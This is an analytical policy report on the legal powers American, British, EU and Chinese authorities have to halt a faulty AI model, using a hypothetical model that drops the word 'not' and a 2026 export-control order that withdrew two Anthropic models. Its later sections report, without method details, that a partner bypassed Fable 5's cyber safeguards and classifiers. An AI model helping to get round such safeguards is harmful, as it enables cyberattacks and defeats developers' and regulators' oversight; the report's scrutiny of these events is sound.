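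Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers put chatbots under Ofcom by regulations. Until such regulations take effect, the gap in Ofcom's authority remains. The regulations can impose duties on providers of "AI services", including duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal AI-generated content, and can give Ofcom power to investigate and fine those providers. They can also address the use of these services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", a list of serious crimes that includes fraud and terrorism offences. If ministers have not put draft regulations before Parliament by 31 December 2026, they must report on their progress by then.

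The power is unusually broad because ministers can amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act for these purposes. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* drew attention to this while the bill was in progress. Both Houses must approve the regulations but ordinarily cannot amend them. This is quicker than passing a new Act each time chatbots change, but it gives Parliament less say over the details.

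It is also limited to illegal content and crime. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* points out that a chatbot can give dangerous advice that breaks no law. A second Act passed in April lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features, which could include chatbots, but it would not help an adult given the same advice.

Parliament went further with tools built for abuse. The Crime and Policing Act creates offences of making, possessing or supplying image generators designed to produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026). The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the child-abuse offence is aimed at AI models optimised for that purpose. These offences apply to the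 model itself, even if someone has downloaded it and runs it at home. Alder would not normally meet the definition because nobody made or adapted it for that use.

### How Ofcom can get a service blocked

Ofcom can fine a company that breaks the Online Safety Act up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it needs a court order to block a website. In serious cases it can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with the service or, if that would not be enough to prevent significant harm, order internet providers to block access from the UK.

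A company must normally still be breaking the law when Ofcom applies to a court for an order against it. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that a company can escape an order by geo-blocking British users, even if it could easily let them back in (Griffiths, 2026). A court can make an interim order before an investigation ends, but Ofcom needs nearly as much evidence for that as for a full order. Griffiths concedes that the process is not "particularly speedy" and suggests a new power to make a company take urgent action while Ofcom investigates.

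By 6 October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, but had collected only £135,000. Most of the companies were small and based overseas. A large AI developer with British offices and customers would be easier to collect from, so a fine might work better against Alder's developer than it did against these companies.

### The missing "not" in two services

Suppose the telephone company's assistant, built on Alder, starts closing the accounts of customers who had asked it not to. In the United States, the FCC could treat this as an unreasonable practice and order the company to stop, although its case would be weaker for customers who lost only their broadband. In the UK, Ofcom sets conditions that every telephone company must meet, and it can order a company to comply and fine it if it does not. Either regulator could in effect make the company disconnect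 the assistant, but, as with an order to the bank, the order would not bind Alder's developer.

Suppose a customer pastes her telephone contract into the developer's public chatbot and asks whether she can leave early. The contract says she may not cancel without paying a fee, but Alder misses the "not" and tells her she may. The FCC has no authority over that answer. Ofcom cannot act on it under the Online Safety Act because wrong advice about a telephone contract is not illegal content, and the new regulations could not change that. The communications regulators can therefore restrict the telephone company's assistant but not the public chatbot, though both have the same fault.

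The fault could also produce something illegal. The developer might give the chatbot pages of instructions, including one not to help write fraudulent messages. If Alder dropped that "not", criminals could use the chatbot to commit a priority offence. Under suitable regulations, Ofcom could investigate the developer, fine it and eventually ask a court to block the chatbot. The developer might then repair Alder, which would help every customer. But it could satisfy Ofcom at lower cost by adding a filter to the public chatbot or shutting out British users, and the telephone company would still have the faulty model.

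A block would not affect most of Alder's business. The telephone company's software reaches the model through a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another and usually has a different internet address from the public chatbot.

| How people reach Alder | Effect of a UK order to block the chatbot's website |
|---|---|
| The public chatbot's website, from the UK | Blocked for most people, though some could get round it with a virtual private network |
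| The chatbot's phone app | May keep working unless the order also covers the app |
| The developer's programming interface | Keeps working unless the order names it too |
| A cloud host's programming interface | Keeps working, because requests go to the host |
| Any service outside the UK | Keeps working |

Ofcom might also try to have the programming interface blocked. The 2026 Act defines an AI service as any internet service capable of generating AI content, which on a plain reading includes an interface sold to businesses. But ministers can exempt particular kinds of service, and they may do so here to prevent a block on one chatbot from disabling software used by hospitals and banks. Even if the interface were blocked, Alder would stay available to customers abroad and through any cloud host that the order did not name.

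If Alder were an open-weight model, someone could also run it on a laptop, with no internet service for a court to block. Ofcom has no power over the laptop either. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom said in November that the Act does not let it regulate devices. Ofcom was explaining why it could not make companies scan people's phones for child-abuse images, but the same limit would apply to a model stored on a device.

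## General government powers that might reach the model itself

Some government powers apply across industries. A president can act in a national emergency, and a consumer agency can act against unfair practices in most kinds of business, so neither would have to show that Alder was part of a car or a medical device. But American lawmakers created these powers for other purposes, such as supplying the army or imposing sanctions on foreign governments, and it is uncertain how far they cover a faulty AI model.

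In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, examined whether the American government could track and license advanced models without new legislation. It concluded that the government could not, although several existing laws might provide some of the authority needed, including the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers and consumer-protection law. A law too weak to support a permanent licensing system might still be strong enough for a single emergency halt, which needs less legal authority. Of those four, the government has since used only export controls to take general-purpose models offline, in June 2026.

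### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the armed forces could get what they needed from American industry. Title I lets the President make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII includes a power to demand information and a procedure for voluntary agreements between companies.

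None of these is a power to withdraw a product, but the President can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the government could try to reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions, or order the others to prioritise other work over dangerous models. By the same logic, the President might reassign the servers that run Alder.

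The developer would have good grounds to object. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without real hardship in the civilian market. Server capacity may well be scarce, but that shortage is unrelated to Alder's tendency to omit the word "not".

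Past use of the Act also gives little support for a halt. The 2024 survey found that no government had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used Title I to get more masks and ventilators made. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was spending money under the Act on a gas pipeline and electricity transmission lines.

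In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Act against an AI developer to get more from its model, rather than to stop it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to let the military use its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Officials said they might otherwise invoke the Act or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) argued more cautiously that whether the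 government could use the Act this way depended on exactly what it demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides.

Courts did not decide whether the Act allowed this, because the government turned to another measure. After Anthropic refused the demand, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) recount. The Pentagon did not at first name its legal basis. The most obvious candidate was a procurement law that lets it exclude a company from contracts for certain national-security systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Such an exclusion does not require a company to switch anything off, but other government agencies announced that they would stop using Anthropic, and some private companies began to move away from its tools.

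The Act is also a somewhat unreliable basis for emergency planning, because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It was next due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the administration was still announcing projects under it three weeks later. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but let the President use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public-health emergency.

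The procedure for voluntary agreements is one of the few parts that do not expire. Rival developers that agreed to withdraw their models together would risk an antitrust case, but they would have a defence if they acted under an agreement approved by the President. The 2024 survey mentions agreements to pause training as a possible use. The procedure might also cover an agreement to take models out of service, but each developer would have to be willing to join.

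### Emergency powers over trade and communications

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, he can prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or its nationals. The order can take effect immediately, without a hearing. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs, but the power to prohibit transactions remains.

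This power is strong against a foreign developer. For example, the President could try to stop American companies from paying for a Chinese model. The power is poorly suited to Alder if the developer is American, because a sale to an American hospital may involve no foreign party and a dropped "not" is not a foreign threat. The President might stop the developer from selling Alder abroad, but every American customer would still be connected.

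The Act also exempts "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988 to keep sanctions from blocking books and films, and later widened it. Nobody has settled whether it covers a model's parameters or the text that a model produces. The closest precedent involves TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. President Trump used the Act to try to ban it in 2020, but two federal courts blocked the restrictions, partly because they would have regulated the exchange of videos and other informational materials. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2024 to force a sale or a ban. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials, like the videos on TikTok. The government would reply that parameters are machinery, since they control what a computer does and no human can read them.

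Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 grants a more drastic power. After proclaiming a national emergency, the President can close certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigation aids. Congress was thinking of radio stations that might guide enemy aircraft, but a very literal reading of the definition might include most computers in a data centre. A neighbouring provision lets the President close wire communication facilities, but only after he proclaims a war or the threat of one.

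Closing the data centres that run Alder would halt the hosted model for everyone, along with any other service on the same machines. The 2024 survey describes such a use as unlikely and unprecedented. A judge would probably want stronger legal authority for it than a rule about navigation beacons.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. By law it cannot use that ban against banks, or against telephone companies when they act as common carriers, but Alder's developer is neither. So the FTC might be able to act against the developer over the loan assistant's fault even though it could not act against the bank.

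A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case if the developer had advertised Alder as reliable for long documents after learning about the dropped "not". If the developer had instead warned everyone that the model makes mistakes, the FTC would have to argue unfairness. It would need to show that the fault causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A loan applicant who was refused could hardly have avoided a model she had never heard of. Showing that the injury outweighs the benefits would be harder, because Alder also does useful work for many other people.

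The FTC cannot order the model offline as soon as it finds the fault. It can bring a case before its own administrative judge, which may take years, or ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction. Courts sometimes grant temporary orders against obvious frauds within days. They would be more cautious about an order that would cut hospitals off from the model, and might instead make the developer warn its customers and fix the fault.

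Some FTC settlements have required companies to delete models. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that similar settlements could require an AI developer to delete a model created in violation of the law. In principle, deletion goes further than a halt, since the developer could not restore the model later. But an order to delete Alder because it misreads some documents would be new, since in cases like Everalbum's the FTC objected to how the company had obtained its data, and the models were small and built for one purpose.

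The FTC has recently focused more on gathering information about chatbots than on restricting general-purpose tools. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It can issue such orders without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In December it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that might burden AI innovation. Future commissioners could take a different approach without a change in the statute.

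### State laws on advanced models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies directly to companies that train the most advanced models. The largest must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and follow them. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

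The law provides no power to withdraw a model. It might not even require the developer to report Alder's fault after a patient died. Reportable incidents include stolen parameters, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

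New York followed a similar course. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, with disclosure requirements, incident reports within 72 hours and financial penalties. The law takes effect in January 2027, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will administer it, though it covers developers whether or not they sell to banks.

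Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three laws leave the same gap, since no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of advanced AI. Without such a requirement, a state has little basis under these laws for ordering a model offline.

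State attorneys general can use older consumer-protection laws to ask a court for an injunction against an unfair business practice, but they would face much the same problems as the FTC. A state court could order the developer to stop serving customers in that state. The developer might well respond by repairing the model for everyone, or it might block only that state.

### The White House Accord and other informal pressure

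On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. They would monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, during training and use. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked and that problems were fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee everyone involved.

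The original document had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aimed to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

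None of the reported terms gives the government or an auditor power to halt a model. If an auditor found the dropped "not", the board committee would be responsible for making sure the company fixed it. The company would not have promised to tell the hospital and could leave Alder running during the repair. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, while Amodei described it as only "a start".

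The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, as it has done with broken privacy promises for many years. Such a case would hold the company responsible for the false claim, but it would not turn a voluntary audit into a revocable licence.

More direct pressure came before the accord. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for national-security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after concerns about a similar policy led him to postpone a ceremony (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another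 one*). The order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The government had not published it by 9 September, when a coalition of advocates asked Trump to do so in a letter released by ARI (2026).

That same June, the administration asked OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-5.6. ARI argues that this request, together with the restrictions on Anthropic's models, created a licensing system in practice without any rules. That fairly describes a request from a government that can also use contracts, export licences and public criticism. A request can be quicker than any of the statutory procedures and can apply to the whole model. But a company can refuse it, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February, and outsiders cannot easily check whether officials had good reasons. Proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act would instead create a statutory halt power.

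### Europe and the United Kingdom

The clearest contrast is Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers in August 2026. It can require fixes from a developer that breaks its duties under the Act, or risk-reduction measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Act calls the measure a "request", but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, so action is unlikely to be immediate. A withdrawal would apply to every industry in the EU, but the developer could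 keep offering the model elsewhere. Alder's fault might not qualify unless it was widespread and serious enough to count as a systemic risk or revealed a breach of the developer's other duties. The Commission does not appear to have used this power to withdraw a model.

The UK has no equivalent law for general-purpose models. Its broadest emergency power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the King, on ministers' advice, make temporary regulations during an emergency. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. An emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare by, for example, disrupting health services, transport, communications or the supply of money. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow the government to confiscate property.

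Ministers could probably use these powers to stop companies from providing Alder in the UK if its fault was endangering patients across the country. A few wrongly refused loans would not justify using them. Ministers would have to show that the need was urgent, the measure was proportionate and existing laws might be too slow or ineffective. The limits of the sector regulators' powers would help their case. Any regulations they made would lapse after seven days unless Parliament approved them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers could make new ones.

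No government has used Part 2. During the pandemic, ministers relied on public-health law and new legislation. Enforcement would also be difficult if Alder's servers were in Virginia. The government could act against the developer's British office, British data centres and internet providers, but the penalty for breaking emergency regulations is at most three months in prison and a fine. An order would therefore probably stop most British use of the model but not halt it worldwide.

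Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can also give a telecommunications operator a secret notice requiring steps they consider necessary for national security, if a judicial commissioner approves. The Act defines operators broadly enough that ministers might try to include a company that provides an online model. That reading has not been tested in public, and because the notices are secret, outsiders cannot easily know whether ministers have tried it.

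Data-protection law has a better record of stopping a chatbot quickly. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Britain's Information Commissioner enforces rules derived from the same EU law and, in urgent cases, can require compliance as little as 24 hours after giving notice. Alder's loan error would fall under these rules too, because a false record that an applicant missed a payment is inaccurate personal data. But the bank would probably be legally responsible for that record, so an order to correct it would be another order to a deployer. The Commissioner would have a better case against Alder's developer if it had unlawfully used personal data to train the model.

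The British government relies heavily on cooperation from the developers of the most advanced models. Its AI Security Institute tests some of these models before release, with the developers' consent, but has no legal power to delay a release or take a model offline.

### China

Chinese regulators have an express power to suspend generative AI services. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued rules for services offered to the public in mainland China. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets the penalty, regulators can order it to correct the problem, or to suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked.

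Regulators have broad grounds to act. Providers must keep prohibited political content out of their models' answers and take effective measures to make the answers accurate and reliable. A regulator could cite the accuracy duty when a model leaves out a "not", without having to prove a catastrophic risk. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch, so officials already know whom to contact.

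The rules cover chatbots and services provided through a programming interface. They exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A hospital's internal tool might therefore be outside them, although other Chinese laws on data and network security could still apply. Like the EU's power, a suspension is limited by geography. It would not recall the open-weight models that companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have already released worldwide.

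Most known orders have been small. In Chongqing, for example, local officials have made websites stop offering access to models such as ChatGPT without the required assessment. In June 2025, several leading chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs during the national university entrance exams, to prevent cheating. It is not publicly known whether the companies were following an order or anticipating one. The chatbots still answered other questions, but the interruption showed that competing developers could switch off the same function at about the same time.

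### The powers compared

The table treats a halt in one country or market separately from a halt everywhere.

| Power and holder | Trigger | Speed | Could it halt the model? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US President) | National defence | Days | Only indirectly, by taking away computing capacity | Threatened in 2026 to obtain Anthropic's technology, not to halt it |
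| Emergency economic powers (US President) | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Immediate | Foreign models in the US, perhaps; a poor fit for an American developer's domestic sales | Courts blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020 |
| Communications Act, section 606 (US President) | Proclaimed emergency or, for wire networks, war or the threat of it | Immediate | Possibly, by closing data centres | No known use against AI |
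| FTC Act (FTC, usually through a court) | Unfair or deceptive practice | Days to years | Possibly, but a narrower order is likelier | Deletion of small, single-purpose models |
| California and New York frontier laws (state authorities) | Failure to publish, report or follow safety plans | Depends on a court case | No | New York's law starts in January 2027 |
| White House Accord (no enforcing authority) | None | None | No, unless a company chooses to | Companies setting up teams and audits |
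| EU AI Act, Article 93 (European Commission) | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk | Probably weeks or longer | Yes, across the EU | No known withdrawal |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK ministers) | Serious national emergency | Immediate | Probably, within the UK | Never used |
| Generative AI rules (Chinese regulators) | Refusal to correct a breach, or a serious breach | Potentially immediate | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Mostly small services |

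## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using two of its general-purpose models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from all customers. The department has no authority over medical devices, vehicles or banks. It relied on export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive American technology to foreigners.

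### Release and withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for cyberdefence. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that might help with a cyberattack. Customers could use Fable 5 through Anthropic or cloud hosts, including Amazon and Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

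American officials had examined Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, the approval had no legal force and did not protect Anthropic from the order three days later.

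The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, broadly, a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, which included some of Anthropic's own employees.

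Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running.

The worldwide halt was therefore a side effect of the order. If Anthropic had already been checking its users' nationality, American hospitals and banks might have kept the models, although they would have had to prevent foreign staff from using them. A developer that builds such checks now could respond to a similar order by withdrawing its models from far fewer users.

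The order also affected the cloud hosts, although Lutnick had written only to Anthropic. When the models returned, Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services as quickly as it could. A regulator may therefore be able to halt a hosted model by writing only to the developer, if the developer can make the hosts cooperate.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government believed that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the underlying model's hacking abilities. Lutnick's letter did not discuss this and referred more generally to the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

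*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a fuller defence of the order by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass and that it could make a "cyber weapon" work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

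Anthropic said the bypass had revealed a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reviewed the report by Amazon's researchers and tested the most serious result on eight other models, all of which could reproduce it, including some much less capable ones. Anthropic accepted that no developer's safeguards are perfect and that somebody would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. But it argued that if officials withdrew every model with a weakness this narrow, developers could hardly release anything new.

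More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The signers know the threat well, though some may also have wanted the models for their own work.

The government's technical case remains hard to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He was answering a congresswoman's question about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, but the department does not appear to have published one for Fable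 5. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's argument about this particular bypass, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Officials may also have had another reason to act. Gizmodo mentions reported worries that organisations connected to China had already gained access to Mythos.

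The choice of company also raised suspicion. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A published standard would have made it easier to tell whether officials were treating Anthropic like its competitors.

### How the order ended

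Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the two sides were meeting almost every day.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a letter. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The company described the listed organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), the letter did not mention any change to the restrictions on Fable 5. For a few days, the government therefore permitted the version with fewer safeguards while still restricting the one with more. This made some sense because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

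A list of permitted customers might be useful in other emergencies. If a regulator had to halt Alder, it could restore access first to the hospitals that needed the model most. That would be much harder than restoring Mythos 5 to a small group of known partners, because Alder's developer may not know which of its users are hospitals.

Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. He wrote that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to deal with the risks, according to Frenkel and Swanson. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

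Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to future models that advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would tell the government about significant bypasses of those safeguards and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

These terms may be sensible, but the two sides settled them in private. Another developer reading Lutnick's letters would not learn how strong its safeguards had to be or which promises had persuaded the department to lift the order.

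### How an "is informed" letter works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences for exports of certain goods, software and technology. Companies can usually check published rules to find out whether they need a licence. The bureau can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation.

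The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Commerce Department had never used one to withdraw a commercial AI model.

The licence requirement worked as a ban in practice until Lutnick lifted it. Formally, Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve particular foreigners. But the company said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and applying separately for every foreigner among them would have been impractical.

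Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules made under the 2018 Act, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

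The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for that concern. But the department used a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner, including citizens of close allies, which the firm calls unprecedented.

The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a chip company in Texas may need a licence to show certain designs to an Indian engineer in its own office. Without the rule, Anthropic might have been able to comply by blocking users outside the United States, which is easier than checking every user's nationality.

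The department could not easily use the same grounds to act against Alder for dropping the word "not". That fault is dangerous because it sends emergency patients to the back of the queue, but it does not make Alder more useful to a foreign intelligence agency. Export control let the department halt a model very quickly, but gave it no general authority to halt one that was merely unsafe.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

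Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its users never receive its parameters. Whether the department could restrict this kind of use depends partly on what it was trying to control, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| What the department controls | Whom it affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Mainly foreign employees who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive the parameters |
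| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who could obtain those answers | A ban on all use needs evidence that the safeguards are inadequate |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software |

Rozenshtein concludes that the legal framework was at least plausible. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might fit that description. The department could then defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, but only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

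Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written with the text available, is more sceptical. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. A transaction must "release" technology or source code to count as a deemed export, and the bureau said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Fable 5 users see neither the model's parameters nor its source code.

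The department might reply that a model's answers give away part of the model. A rival developer can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

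The comparison is good, though it may understate how practical distillation is. Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have used distillation to extract abilities from its models. The danger may be a good reason to change the rules, but it does not mean the existing rules cover it.

The bureau's earlier advice also weakens the department's case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on those opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that its supporters thought the bureau lacked this power, though the government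 could argue that the bill would only clarify an existing power.

The regulations also exempt software that is widely available to the public. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic might have used this exemption. The exemption would probably fit an open-weight model better. Export control may therefore be legally weakest for the models that are hardest to withdraw in practice.

### The lawsuit and the questions in Congress

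Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. They would have lost access even if Anthropic had managed to separate foreign users from American ones.

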